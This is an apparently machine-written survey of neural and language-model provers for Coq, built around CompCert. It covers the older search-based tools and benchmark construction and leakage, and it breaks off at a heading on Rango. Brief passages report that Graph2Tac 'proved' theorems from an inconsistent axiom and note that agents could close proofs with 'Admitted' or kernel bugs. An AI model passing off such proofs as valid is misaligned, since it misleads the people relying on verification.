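# Language-model provers for Coq on compiler and systems proofs

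## Coq proofs, verified compilers and the task set to an automatic prover

A language-model prover for Coq is a program that writes formal proofs with a large language model and checks them with Coq. Coq is a proof assistant, software in which people state theorems in a formal language and build proofs that a computer can verify. Its official name has been the Rocq Prover since version 9.0, released in 2025. Mathematicians use it, and so do engineers who want to prove that a program meets its specification. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) lists the CompCert C compiler, the CertiKOS operating system and the FSCQ file system among notable verified software, and all three rest on Coq proofs. Such proofs take experts years to write by hand. Researchers began training neural networks to write some of them in the late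 2010s, and since 2024 they have increasingly turned to large language models.

### A small theorem and its proof

*Cobblestone* (Kasibatla, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the lemma below as its running example. A lemma is a theorem used mainly to prove other theorems. This one comes from coq-wigderson, a Coq project about graph coloring, and is shown here without its module prefixes.

```
Lemma in_adj_exists : forall g i j,
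  In i (adj g j) ->
  exists v, find j g = Some v /\ In i v.
```

Here `g` is a graph, stored as a table that lists the neighbors of each node. The function `find j g` looks up node `j` and returns `Some v` if the table holds a set `v` for it, and `None` if it does not. The function `adj g j` does the same look-up but returns the empty set when there is no entry. The arrow means "implies" and `/\` means "and". So the lemma reads: if `i` is among the neighbors of `j`, then the table has an entry for `j`, and `i` belongs to that entry. A human reader sees at once why this holds, since nothing belongs to the empty set. Coq needs the argument in full:

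```
Proof.
  intros g i j H.
  unfold adj in *.
  destruct find eqn:E in *.
  - hammer.
  - rewrite empty_iff in H. contradiction.
Qed.
```

This is a proof script, and each command between `Proof` and `Qed` is a tactic. A tactic changes the proof state, which consists of the goals still to be proved and the assumptions available for proving them. The tactic `intros` gives names to the variables and to the assumption `H`, and `unfold` replaces `adj` by its definition. The proof state then looks like this, with the assumption above the line and the goal below it:

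```
H : In i (match find j g with Some a => a | None => empty end)
--------------------------------------------------------------
exists v, find j g = Some v /\ In i v
```

The next tactic, `destruct`, splits the proof into cases according to the result of the look-up. One goal becomes two subgoals:

```
Subgoal 1                              Subgoal 2
E : find j g = Some n                  E : find j g = None
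H : In i n                             H : In i empty
-----------------------------------    -----------------------------------
exists v, Some n = Some v /\ In i v    exists v, None = Some v /\ In i v
```

In subgoal 1, `v` can be the set `n`, and the tactic `hammer` finds this automatically. It calls CoqHammer, a tool that passes a goal to external automatic solvers and rebuilds their answer as a Coq proof. In subgoal 2, the assumption `H` is impossible, so the subgoal can be proved even though `None` never equals `Some v`. CoqHammer fails on this subgoal, so the script uses `empty_iff`, an earlier lemma that the empty set has no members, and finishes by contradiction. A premise is a lemma or definition, such as `empty_iff`, that is already available for a proof to use. Once no goals remain, `Qed` completes the proof.

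Induction divides a goal in a similar way. To prove `n + 0 = n` for every natural number, the tactic `induction n` leaves one subgoal for zero and another for the successor of some `n'`, with `n' + 0 = n'` as an extra assumption. CoqHammer cannot perform induction, a serious limitation in proofs about programs because programs and their executions are mostly inductive structures.

### CompCert and the price of its proofs

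CompCert is a C compiler for critical embedded software, written principally by Xavier Leroy of the French research institute INRIA. Compilers are a natural target for verification because a bug in one can silently turn a correct program into a faulty executable. According to the CompCert manual, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers and found that every compiler they tested generated wrong code. They found middle-end bugs in every compiler except CompCert, which they tested for about six CPU-years. CompCert is also used in industry. According to its project page, it qualified in March 2026 for a flight computer of the ATR 42/72 aircraft.

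CompCert's central theorem, semantic preservation, covers every source program. If CompCert produces assembly code without reporting an error, the code's observable behavior is one that the C source allows. Observable behavior covers input and output, accesses to volatile variables (memory that hardware may also read or change), and whether and how the program terminates. It excludes running time and memory consumption. The C standard permits anything to happen when a program has undefined behavior, such as reading past the end of an array. *The structure of CompCert*, from AbsInt, the company that markets the compiler, states that the compiled code may improve on the source by replacing undefined behavior with more defined behavior.

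The proof follows the structure of the compiler. It covers 8 intermediate languages and 15 passes between C and assembly, and each pass translates the program to a lower level or optimizes it. Every pass has its own preservation proof, and the final theorem chains them together. The usual method for a single pass is simulation. The person writing the proof defines a relation between the states of the original program and those of the translated one, then shows that each step of the original corresponds to steps of the translation that have the same visible effects and restore the relation. This requires one case for every kind of step. *Formal Certification of a Compiler Back-end*, Leroy's 2006 account of the project's first half, describes one translation that alone takes 35 cases. Compiler textbooks treat the layout of a function's stack frame as obvious, but Leroy had to split its proof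 in two and discovered that the translation is correct only if every frame is smaller than 2³² bytes.

The standard measure of this effort is that the proofs are eight times as large as the compiler. Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues (2024) repeat the figure in *Rango*, as do Kasibatla and colleagues. It goes back to Leroy's 2006 count and is only approximate. He had about 35,000 lines of Coq, 13 percent of which defined the compiler. The whole Coq development was therefore nearly eight times the size of the compiler, and everything other than the compiler was about seven times its size. Of the Coq source, 50 percent was proof scripts and another 22 percent was the statements of theorems and lemmas with their supporting definitions. The rest of the non-compiler code was language semantics, directives and custom tactics. Counting scripts alone gives roughly four lines of proof for each line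 of compiler.

The figures for later versions are similar. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009) reports 42,000 lines and about three person-years of work, with 76 percent of the lines in the correctness proof and 14 percent in the compilation algorithms, a ratio of a little over five to one. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives totals of 50,000 lines and four person-years. Other projects require similar effort. Bayazıt and colleagues, for example, cite 8.9 lines of proof per line of code for the verification of Haskell's containers library. Revisions add to this effort, since even a small change to verified software can force heavy editing of its proofs.

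### What the tool receives and what it must produce

Researchers ask an automatic prover to prove a given theorem, which is a much narrower task than verifying a program. People have already written the program, the definitions and the theorem statement. They have also stated, and usually proved, the lemmas earlier in the same file and in the files it imports. The tool may use all of this. Within a limit on time or on the number of attempts, it must produce a proof script that takes Coq from the initial proof state to one with no goals left, ending in a proof that Coq accepts. The success rate is the share of attempted theorems that the tool proves. Researchers compare these tools on test theorems that include CompCert's own lemmas.

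A case from CompCert shows how much the human part contributes. Compiler passes rearrange memory, and CompCert describes such a rearrangement by a mapping between memory blocks. The lemma `memval_inject_compose` concerns two rearrangements in a row: if the mapping `f` relates a stored value `v1` to `v2`, and `g` relates `v2` to `v3`, then the combined mapping relates `v1` to `v3`. Thompson and colleagues report that their prover, Rango, found this proof:

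```
intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor. auto.
eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.
```

The two `inv` tactics split each assumption into the cases in which it could hold. The last line applies `val_inject_compose`, the corresponding fact for ordinary values, which CompCert's developers had proved in another file. Their proof is longer and involves arithmetic on pointer offsets. Without that lemma, Rango would have had to do the same arithmetic in its own proof or invent the lemma, and the task does not include inventing lemmas.

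Much of the difficulty of a compiler proof lies in choosing the semantics of each language and the relation between program states, and in dividing the argument into pieces small enough to prove. People did this for CompCert, so a tool that proves a third of its lemmas has not done a third of the work of verifying it. The tool takes over only the writing of proof scripts, which made up half of the Coq text in 2006 and may have taken more or less than half of the labor.

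### What Coq's acceptance guarantees

A proof in English needs a competent reader to judge it, but Coq can check a proof mechanically because it treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term (in effect, a small program) of that type. Tactics only build the term. The kernel, the small part of Coq that checks finished proofs, then tests whether the term has the required type and rejects it if it does not. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that a tactic may therefore work in any way at all, even by calling outside programs, without adding to what users have to trust. The same holds for a language model. It can be wrong nine times out of ten without affecting soundness, and a tool can ask it for many scripts and keep whichever one passes. CompCert uses a similar arrangement for the algorithm that assigns variables to processor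 registers. The algorithm was too awkward to prove correct, so Leroy left it unverified and proved the correctness of a simple checker that inspects each of its results.

The kernel checks a term against a statement, but people must decide whether the statement expresses what the engineer meant. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program would satisfy the correctness theorem. Less extreme gaps occur in practice. PowerPC instructions can hold constants of only 16 bits, but CompCert's *Module Asm*, the file that defines the assembly language for the proof, does not model this limit; if a constant is too large, the assembler reports an error later. Monniaux and Boulmé also describe a mistake in how CompCert handled C's scoping rules, which gave an array three bytes where the standard requires four. An automatic prover that receives a fixed statement can neither cause nor fix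 such errors.

Axioms, which are statements that Coq takes as true without proof, can also let a false result through. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a developer who means to declare some natural number below 10 but types 0 instead of 10. No natural number is below 0, so the declaration introduces a contradiction, from which any theorem can be proved. CompCert uses a few general logical axioms, such as the excluded middle (every statement is either true or false), but logicians have shown that these do not introduce a contradiction. Coq also has options that switch off some of the kernel's checks, and with one of these checks off, falsehood can be proved in a few lines.

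An unfinished proof can be as harmful as a bad axiom. The tactic `admit` marks a proof hole, where part of the argument is missing. Coq rejects `Qed` if the script has a hole, but the command `Admitted` closes the proof anyway and adds the statement as an axiom that other proofs can use. This is a minor concern for a tool that supplies only the text between `Proof` and `Qed`, but a practical one for coding agents, which can edit whole files and so need additional checks.

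Finally, the kernel is a program and has bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug found in Coq per year. They think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit one by mistake without inspection or testing catching it. Their argument depends on the developers not deliberately trying to get a false proof accepted. It is slightly weaker for a program that tries script after script and keeps the first one that passes, though a wrong statement or a stray axiom still seems a more likely source of error.

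### Two ways of using a model

In tactic-by-tactic search, the model receives the current proof state and proposes the next tactic. Coq runs it and returns an error, a new proof state, or a state without goals, which ends the search. After an error, the program tries another tactic or starts again, depending on the tool. This approach has the advantage that the model always works from the actual proof state. In the graph lemma, it would see both subgoals and the exact form of `H` before handling either case. But a proof of twenty tactics takes at least twenty predictions, each with several plausible candidates, so the number of possible paths grows quickly. Kasibatla and colleagues argue that such a search is also short-sighted, because it is guided by the local proof state rather than an overall plan.

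In whole-proof generation, the model writes a complete script in one answer, so it can set out an entire argument, with the induction or case split at the top and a subproof for each case. However, it must write the later tactics without access to the proof states they will meet. For the graph lemma, it would have to predict that the case split leaves the assumption `In i empty`, and that a suitable lemma about the empty set exists and is called `empty_iff`. Coq normally stops at the first error, so one bad tactic near the beginning makes the script fail even if everything after it is sound. Kasibatla and colleagues attribute the method's success largely to the reasoning ability of proprietary models such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their tool, Cobblestone, starts with whole proofs and returns to the intermediate proof states where those proofs fail.

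## How the earlier provers worked

Researchers usually compare the newer systems with five older tools: Proverbot9001, QEDCartographer, Tactician, Graph2Tac and CoqHammer. CoqHammer passes a whole goal to outside solvers. The other four search for a proof one tactic at a time and differ mainly in how they choose the next tactic and which partial proof they extend. None of the five uses a large language model.

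### Proverbot9001

*Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues, 2019) introduced Proverbot9001 and tested it on CompCert. To choose a tactic, the tool first finds the assumption whose text most resembles the goal. A small neural network then assigns a probability to each tactic name from only three inputs, which are the first symbol of the goal, the first symbol of that assumption, and the previous tactic. Recurrent networks, which read a formula one symbol at a time, score the possible arguments. An argument can be a symbol from the goal, an assumption, or an earlier lemma, though by default the tool considers lemmas only from the current file. It ranks each combination of tactic and argument by the product of their scores.

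The CompCert theorem `eval_mulhs`, for example, states that a function for building a multiplication expression agrees with its specification. At the start of the proof, Proverbot9001 proposes `econstructor`, `eauto` and `unfold binary_constructor_sound`. Coq runs all three, and the tool makes new predictions from each resulting proof state. The search is depth-first, so it follows the most likely tactic as far as it can and backs up when that path fails. In the main experiments, it tried three tactics at each state and went at most six tactics deep.

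Proverbot9001 uses some simple rules to keep its search small. It abandons a path if the new proof state is at least as hard as an earlier one, for example if it has the same goal and fewer assumptions. Once it has proved a subgoal, it never looks for another proof. It also counts depth separately for each subgoal, so a proof with many cases can be long without any chain of tactics exceeding the limit. Among the theorems it proved, the longest human proof had 25 commands, or 256 when written out one by one, and Proverbot9001's own proof had 267.

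The researchers trained the tool on 162 CompCert files and tested it on the 501 theorems in 13 others. It proved 97, or 19.4 percent, the figure that later papers quote. The training proofs came from the same project as the test theorems, so the test did not measure performance on unfamiliar software. The CompCert-trained networks had success rates between 13.5 and 17.7 percent on three other Coq libraries, which covered category theory, floating-point numbers and set theory.

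Much of this result came from the search. When Proverbot9001 considered only one command per state, and so did no real search, it proved 28 theorems instead of 97. Its three highest-ranked commands included the human's command only 39 percent of the time. For 49 of the 97 theorems, the human proof used commands that Proverbot9001 cannot produce, so the tool found a different proof.

### QEDCartographer

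Proverbot9001 ranks tactics by how likely a person would be to write them next, which is only a rough guide to whether they bring the proof closer to completion. *QEDCartographer* (Sanchez-Stern, Varghese et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with the theorem `n + 0 = n`, which needs induction. Proverbot9001's predictor gives `intros` a probability of 52 percent and `induction n` 21 percent, so the search begins with `intros`. The predictor then never proposes induction, because people rarely write `induction n` directly after `intros n`. The search tries `unfold`, `symmetry` and `destruct` instead, and reaches the example's shortened time limit before it returns to the start.

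QEDCartographer keeps the tactic predictor and adds a network that estimates how many more tactics each goal needs. It searches with A*, a standard method for finding short paths, and always extends the partial proof with the lowest estimated total length. This total is the tactics used so far plus the estimated number remaining. In the example, QEDCartographer also starts with `intros`, because its estimated total is 4.0 tactics, compared with 6.0 for `induction n`. But every tactic it tries after `intros` raises the estimate to at least 6.1, so the search switches to `induction n` and completes the proof three tactics later.

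The team trained the estimator with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward. This is difficult for proofs because the only certain reward comes when the whole proof is finished. Rewarding the program for simplifying goals can backfire. For instance, the tactic `exfalso` replaces any goal with `False`, which is very simple, but using it usually leaves the proof stuck.

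The researchers' solution was to learn from each subgoal. A goal that needs *n* more tactics should have the value γⁿ, where γ is a constant below 1. If a tactic leaves several subgoals, their values are multiplied. With γ = 0.9, a subgoal one tactic from completion has the value 0.9 and a subgoal five tactics away has 0.59. Their product is 0.53, or 0.9⁶, which correctly represents six remaining tactics. The training target for a goal *s* is

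V(s) = max over tactics a of [ γ × product of V(s′) over the subgoals s′ left by a ].

A tactic that finishes a goal leaves no subgoals, and an empty product equals 1, so the goal receives the value γ without any separate reward. The network can therefore learn from every completed subgoal. The team first trained it on the lengths of human proofs and then on its own attempts. To save time, they used only subgoals whose human proofs had three to five tactics.

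QEDCartographer improved moderately on Proverbot9001. The main test used CoqGym, a collection of 124 open-source Coq projects. According to Sanchez-Stern and colleagues, with a limit of 512 search steps, QEDCartographer proved 2,445 test theorems and Proverbot9001 proved 2,259. The difference is 186 theorems, or 8 percent, although the paper's text gives 11 percent. Without a step limit, Proverbot9001 proved 2,400, so most of QEDCartographer's advantage came from finding proofs sooner. On theorems that both tools proved, QEDCartographer's proofs averaged 5.9 tactics and Proverbot9001's averaged 7.9. The paper also reports a success rate of 21.4 percent, but 2,445 of the stated 12,161 test theorems is 20.1 percent.

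Proverbot9001's 13 CompCert test files yielded 507 theorems in this study, and QEDCartographer proved 103 of them. The researchers calculated that even a perfect estimator could complete only 3,743 of the 5,858 subgoals in those files, because it can choose only among the tactics the predictor offers.

### Tactician and Graph2Tac

Tactician is a Coq plugin that chooses tactics by copying them from earlier proofs. *The Tactician (extended version)* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) describes how users can request either the next tactic or a complete proof. Thompson and colleagues treat Tactician as the strongest tool before Rango.

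Tactician keeps a database of proof states, each with the tactic someone used there. For a new state, it computes hand-designed features, looks up the stored states with the most similar features, and tries their tactics in order of similarity. This method, called nearest-neighbor search, involves no neural network or training, so Tactician can use a new proof as soon as it enters the database. To build a complete proof, Tactician explores partial proofs up to a search limit, then raises the limit and starts again if it has found nothing. Like Proverbot9001, it does not reopen an independent subgoal it has already proved.

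*Tactic Learning and Proving for the Coq Proof Assistant* (Blaauwbroek, Urban and Geuvers, 2020) reports an early test in which the nearest-neighbor method proved 39.3 percent of the lemmas in Coq's standard library. *Graph2Tac* (Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues, 2024) reports a later test on 2,000 theorems from Coq packages outside the training data, with ten minutes for each theorem on one processor. The method proved 25.8 percent when it could use the 1,000 most recent proof steps, including those in the current file, and 15.0 percent when it could use only proofs from the training data. Further tests showed that much of the difference came from proofs earlier in the same file.

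Tactician can only repeat tactics exactly as they appear in earlier proofs. If an earlier proof contains `rewrite empty_iff in H`, Tactician can propose that command again, but it cannot replace `empty_iff` with a different lemma.

Graph2Tac, the neural prover the 2024 paper is named after, can make such substitutions. It runs on Tactician's platform and uses the same search, but it chooses a tactic pattern such as `rewrite _ in _` from a fixed list and then fills the blanks with lemmas, definitions or assumptions. Its main innovation is a way to handle definitions that did not exist when the network was trained. A network normally represents each definition by a list of numbers learned in training, so it has no list for a function in a new project.

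To solve this problem, Graph2Tac represents definitions and proof states as graphs. Edges connect each variable to the place that introduces it and each named function to its definition. During training, the network learns a list of 128 numbers for each definition and how to calculate that list from the definition's graph. For a new project, it calculates the missing lists, starting with the definitions that others depend on. For the function `adj` in the graph-coloring lemma, it would first need the lists for `find` and the empty set. This process raised the success rate from 17.4 to 26.1 percent on the same test.

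Graph2Tac cannot learn new tactics from the proofs around it, and it cannot write a compound expression such as `n + 1` as an argument. Its strengths therefore differ from those of the nearest-neighbor method. In a simulation that gave each tool half the time, their combined success rate was 33.2 percent.

These percentages exclude two packages. The researchers left one out because Graph2Tac had proved a significant number of the theorems in it from an inconsistent axiom. The package's developers had not intended the axiom for ordinary proofs, but the search could not distinguish it from a legitimate premise. Coq accepted the proofs, so the researchers found the problem only when they examined the results after the test.

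### CoqHammer

CoqHammer first uses machine learning to select lemmas that may help with the goal. It then translates the goal and these lemmas into first-order logic, which is simpler than Coq's logic, and sends them to automatic provers such as Vampire, E, Z3 and CVC4. If one of them finds a proof, CoqHammer runs Coq's own proof-search tactics with the lemmas used in that proof. This last step, called reconstruction, is necessary because Coq's kernel does not accept the outside prover's answer as evidence. Reconstruction sometimes fails, which leaves the goal open even though an outside prover has solved the translated version.

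*Proof Automation with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that a hammer either solves the goal completely or leaves it unchanged, so a failed call gives the user no partial proof to continue.

The translation also explains why CoqHammer cannot perform induction. By the principle of induction, any property P that holds for 0, and that holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, is true of every natural number. First-order logic cannot express this as a single statement because it can quantify over numbers but not over properties. Someone would have to choose a particular P and give the solver the corresponding instance of the principle. In a difficult proof, finding the right P often takes most of the effort, since the obvious choice may be too weak for the step from n to n + 1. CoqHammer can use inductive facts that people have already proved. For example, it can apply the standard library's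 lemma `plus_n_O`, which states that `n = n + 0`, but it cannot derive the lemma from the definition of addition. *Planning to Hammer* (2026) says that CoqHammer also handles deep case analysis and long chains of intermediate steps badly.

CoqHammer's success rate varies greatly between sets of theorems. *Hammer for Coq* (Czajka and Kaliszyk, 2018) reports that it proved 40.8 percent of the theorems in Coq's standard library, in about 40 seconds each on eight processors. It proved 17.4 percent in the Graph2Tac test. Blaauwbroek and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned the translation to the standard library, though running it on a single processor may also have lowered the rate. It proved only 7 percent of the 501 CompCert theorems.

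CoqHammer was more useful as part of a search than on its own. When Sanchez-Stern and colleagues let Proverbot9001 call CoqHammer after every tactic, the number of CompCert theorems proved rose from 97 to 138. CoqHammer alone had proved about 35, so the two tools run separately would have proved at most about 132. At least a few theorems therefore needed both tools in the same proof, with Proverbot9001 breaking up the goal and CoqHammer finishing the pieces.

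### What held them back

Proverbot9001 made little use of the surrounding project. In its default configuration, it could not have proposed `val_inject_compose`, the lemma from another file that Rango's proof of `memval_inject_compose` uses. Tactician and Graph2Tac used much more of the project, but Tactician drew only on recent proofs and Graph2Tac only on definitions and lemmas.

The tactic-by-tactic tools also lacked an overall plan, a weakness Kasibatla and colleagues criticize in this kind of search. QEDCartographer estimates the number of steps needed, which helps the search abandon a poor start, but the estimate doesn't show what those steps should be.

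Searching for longer proofs also took a lot of computation. With three candidate tactics at each state, Proverbot9001 could generate up to 12 partial proofs of a single goal when searching to depth two, 120 at depth four and 1,092 at depth six. It proved 26, 70 and 97 CompCert theorems at these depths, so going from depth four to depth six multiplied the possible partial proofs by about nine and added 27 theorems. At depth twelve, the maximum would be almost 800,000. Dividing a goal into independent subgoals reduces the number of partial proofs, because the numbers for each subgoal are added instead of multiplied, but the tool must first find the tactic that divides the goal.

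Proverbot9001 proved 89 (35 percent) of the 256 CompCert theorems whose human proofs had ten commands or fewer, and 8 of the 245 theorems with longer human proofs.

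## The test theorems: CoqStoq, CompCert and newer projects

Proverbot9001's main test drew only on CompCert. CoqGym covers a wider range of projects, but it dates from 2019. *CoqPyt* (Carrott, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) noted that CoqGym's maintainers had updated it only for Coq 8.10 and 8.12, when the newest version was 8.19. The same six researchers and three others later developed Rango and a larger, newer dataset called CoqStoq. Several later teams have tested their provers on CoqStoq, usually on a small sample of its theorems.

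### Building the dataset

Rango's developers began with the GitHub repositories whose main language was Coq on 5 November 2023. They compiled the code with Coq 8.18, so that all the theorems work under one version, and then used CoqPyt to step through the proofs.

CoqPyt is a Python library that communicates with Coq through coq-lsp, a program that lets code editors query Coq about an open file. For each proof step, it records the step's text, the goals before it, and the premises (lemmas, definitions and notations) that the step uses. Carrott and colleagues illustrate this with a lemma about reversing lists, `rev (l1 ++ l2) = rev l2 ++ rev l1`, where `++` joins two lists. In the case where `l1` is empty, the goal becomes `rev l2 = rev l2 ++ nil`, and the next step is `rewrite app_nil_r`. CoqPyt records this goal and links the step to `app_nil_r`, the library lemma that joining an empty list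 to the end of a list changes nothing. Earlier Python tools for Coq did not record the premises of each step. Training a model to use retrieved lemmas requires this information, because it shows which of the many available lemmas a person chose.

The extraction does not always work. In a trial, CoqPyt processed 193 of CompCert's 259 files. Of the rest, 58 produced Coq errors, 6 ran out of memory and 2 crashed. CoqStoq also has omissions. According to its GitHub repository, coq-lsp failed on 49 files from the four-color project even though Coq could compile them. Little is missing as a result, because each file holds only one single-tactic proof.

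The finished dataset covers 2,226 repositories, with 196,929 theorems and 2,225,515 proof steps, an average of about 11 steps per theorem. The developers divided it into three parts:

- 181,562 theorems for training;
- 4,971 for validation, which means comparing versions of a model during development;
- 10,396 for the benchmark, on which they report results.

CoqStoq's training split excludes every benchmark project, so Rango's fine-tuning included no CompCert files. During testing, a prover may still use the CompCert proofs and lemmas that precede the theorem it is proving.

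For each benchmark theorem, the repository stores the project, the file, and the positions where the statement and the proof begin and end. The prover therefore works in the original file, with the project's own definitions and notation. The developers shuffled the theorems, so the first 500 are a random sample.

### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark consists of 12 projects that the developers considered well maintained.

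| Project | Subject | Theorems | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| CompCert | C compiler | 6,091 | 58.6% |
| FourColor | Four-color theorem | 1,341 | 12.9% |
| MathClasses | Abstract algebra | 763 | 7.3% |
| Buchberger | Algorithm for systems of polynomials | 658 | 6.3% |
| RegLang | Theory of regular languages | 318 | 3.1% |
| PolTac | Tactics for polynomial arithmetic | 259 | 2.5% |
| Huffman | Data-compression algorithm | 256 | 2.5% |
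| Zfc | Set theory | 207 | 2.0% |
| ZornsLemma | Set theory | 175 | 1.7% |
| ExtLib | General-purpose library | 165 | 1.6% |
| DBLib | Variable binding in formal languages | 138 | 1.3% |
| HoareTut | Tutorial on reasoning about programs | 25 | 0.2% |

CompCert is the only compiler and the only large piece of systems software. Most of the other theorems belong to mathematics or general libraries. Buchberger and Huffman verify algorithms, but these are small and self-contained compared with a compiler.

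A single success rate for the whole benchmark is therefore a weighted average:

overall rate = 0.586 × rate on CompCert + 0.414 × rate on everything else.

A tool could reach 30 percent overall by proving 30 percent of the theorems in both CompCert and the other projects, or by proving 45 percent in CompCert and 9 percent in the rest. Raising a tool's rate on CompCert by ten percentage points adds almost six points to the total, while the same improvement on HoareTut adds about 0.02. Rango's overall rate of 32.0 percent is close to its rate on CompCert, but its rates on the other projects range from 13 to 83 percent. The unweighted average of its 12 project rates is about 38 percent. For a reader interested in compilers, the CompCert rate is more useful than the total.

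Most of the theorems have short proofs. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) reports that about 92 percent of the human proofs in CoqStoq's test split have 30 steps or fewer, and about 96 percent have 50 or fewer. CoqGym's test set has a similar distribution of proof lengths. A prover can therefore have a high success rate on either set while failing on nearly all the theorems with long proofs.

Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, raise a different objection, that CoqStoq and CoqGym contain little code in which several threads run at once or share memory that they can change. They argue that proofs about real software become hardest with such code. CompCert is a sequential program. Most of their tests address this gap, with 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a Coq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, and 217 about Rust's standard libraries.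 CompCert's theorems are still a sensible test for compiler proofs, but results on them are weak evidence of how a prover would do on, for example, an operating system's locking code.

### Reuse and sampling since 2025

CoqStoq has no numbered editions, and its repository had published no releases as of May 2026. Researchers can add projects of their own to it, but the 2026 studies still draw on the original test theorems. At least four groups used them between April and October 2026:

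- Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, a team at Peking University, took 200 random theorems.
- Zhou and colleagues, from Nanjing University, ETH Zurich and Birkbeck, took 100 random theorems.
- Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, from the University of Alabama and Auburn University, took 100 theorems but no more than 10 from any project.
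- Kan and colleagues, from Singapore Management University and the Barkhausen Institut in Dresden, took all 318 theorems of RegLang, because earlier provers had done especially badly on it.

These samples test different things. A random sample of 100 should contain about 59 CompCert theorems, whereas Ryan and colleagues' sample contains 10. The RegLang sample contains no theorems about software. Ryan and colleagues also excluded any theorem whose prompt exceeded 24,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Since the prompt included everything before the theorem in its file, this rule tends to remove theorems near the end of long files.

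Small samples also make the results less certain. The best model in the Alabama and Auburn study proved 12 of 100 theorems, with a reported 95 percent confidence interval of 7.0 to 19.8 percent. A difference of a few percentage points between two tools on different samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Leakage and the filter against it

Leakage occurs when a model's training data contains test theorems or their proofs. A model that has seen a proof may reproduce it from memory, and Coq will accept it like any other correct proof. The success rate then overstates how well the model would do on a new project.

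Test theorems can end up in the training data even when the benchmark projects are excluded, because Coq developers often copy files from one repository to another. A project that builds on CompCert, for instance, may include some of CompCert's files. Rango's developers therefore compared the theorem statements and removed every training file that contained an exact match with a test theorem. Removing the whole file is sensible because a file with one copied theorem probably contains others.

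The filter misses reworded theorems. For example, `forall n, n + 0 = n` and `forall m, m + 0 = m` mean the same thing, but their text differs. An exact comparison would also miss a lemma with reordered assumptions or a renamed function, even if its proof were almost identical.

The filter also cannot remove anything from DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the base model that the developers fine-tuned to make Rango. Its pretraining data are not public, but such data often include public GitHub code, and every project in the benchmark is on GitHub. The same problem affects proprietary models such as GPT-4, which researchers use without fine-tuning.

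Leakage can also occur through the prompt. If two test theorems come from the same file, the text before the second may include the human proof of the first. Ryan and colleagues replaced the affected theorems and checked every prompt for test proofs. Their check rules out copying from the prompt, but the models could still have reproduced proofs from their pretraining data.

### Projects newer than the models

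A more reliable safeguard is to test a model on a post-cutoff project, one first published after the model's training data were collected. Rango's developers added two such projects to CoqStoq as a "cutoff" split, with 483 theorems from coq-bb5 and 688 from PnVRocqLib. They compared Rango with Tactician, which has no pretrained model and so cannot benefit from this kind of leakage. Rango proved 29 percent more theorems than Tactician on the main benchmark but only 6 percent more on the two newer projects. Leakage could explain part of this change, but so could the subject matter, since both newer projects are mathematics.

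Kasibatla and colleagues tested Cobblestone on a random sample of 100 theorems from each of four sources. The table gives the full size of each collection they sampled.

| Source | First commit | Theorems | Subject |
|---|---|---:|---|
| CoqGym test set | 2019 or earlier | 12,161 | Mixed software and mathematics |
| coq-wigderson | March 2022 | 174 | Software: a verified graph-coloring algorithm |
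| coq-bb5 | April 2024 | 1,446 | Mathematics: how long small Turing machines can run before halting |
| PnVRocqLib | August 2024 | 810 | Mathematics: logic and Boolean algebra |

The CoqGym sample draws on 26 projects, including verdi-raft, which verifies distributed software, and a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. GPT-4, Cobblestone's main model, has a pretraining cutoff of September 2021, so its training data may include the CoqGym theorems. The other three projects appeared after the cutoff, which gives their theorems the best protection against leakage. Of the 300 theorems sampled from them, 200 are mathematics and 100 concern a single algorithm. They are the least similar to CompCert because none comes from a compiler or an operating system.

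The reported sizes of these sets vary between papers. *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers* (2026) gives CoqGym's test set as 13,137 theorems in 27 projects, but also uses Proverbot9001 results that cover 11,998 theorems in a newer version of Coq. CoqStoq's count for coq-bb5 is much lower than Cobblestone's, partly because CoqStoq leaves out four files that take more than two minutes to compile.

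Differences between Coq versions also limit which theorems two tools can both be tested on. Sun and colleagues compared their prover with Cobblestone on the 222 theorems that appear in both CoqStoq and Cobblestone's samples. The figures they report for Rango and Tactician equal the averages of those tools' published rates on the coq-bb5 and PnVRocqLib samples. This suggests that about 200 of the 222 theorems come from these two mathematics projects. When Zhou and colleagues reran Cobblestone on its own PnVRocqLib sample under Coq 8.18, it could start on only 71 of the 100 theorems.

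A post-cutoff project also loses its value as a test of unseen proofs when newer models appear. *Planning to Hammer* reuses the CoqGym and coq-wigderson samples with GPT-5.2, a model from 2025. By then coq-wigderson had been public for about three years, so GPT-5.2's training data may well include it. The study also adds 58 verification problems translated into Coq from Verus, a verification tool for Rust programs. These add more software to the tests, but the original problems were already public.

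Zhou and colleagues addressed the problem by sampling 100 proofs from a newer project, Parcas. Its developers first uploaded it on 29 May 2026, about five weeks after the release of the DeepSeek model in the experiment. The date rules out training on the uploaded repository, though a new project may contain lemmas copied or adapted from older projects.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) uses statements that nobody had proved before, so a model cannot have memorized their proofs, although it may know proofs of similar theorems. This is also closer to the work of a compiler developer, who needs proofs of new theorems. But without human proofs, researchers have no reference for proof length and cannot be sure in advance that the statements are provable.

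## Rango: retrieving similar proofs at every step

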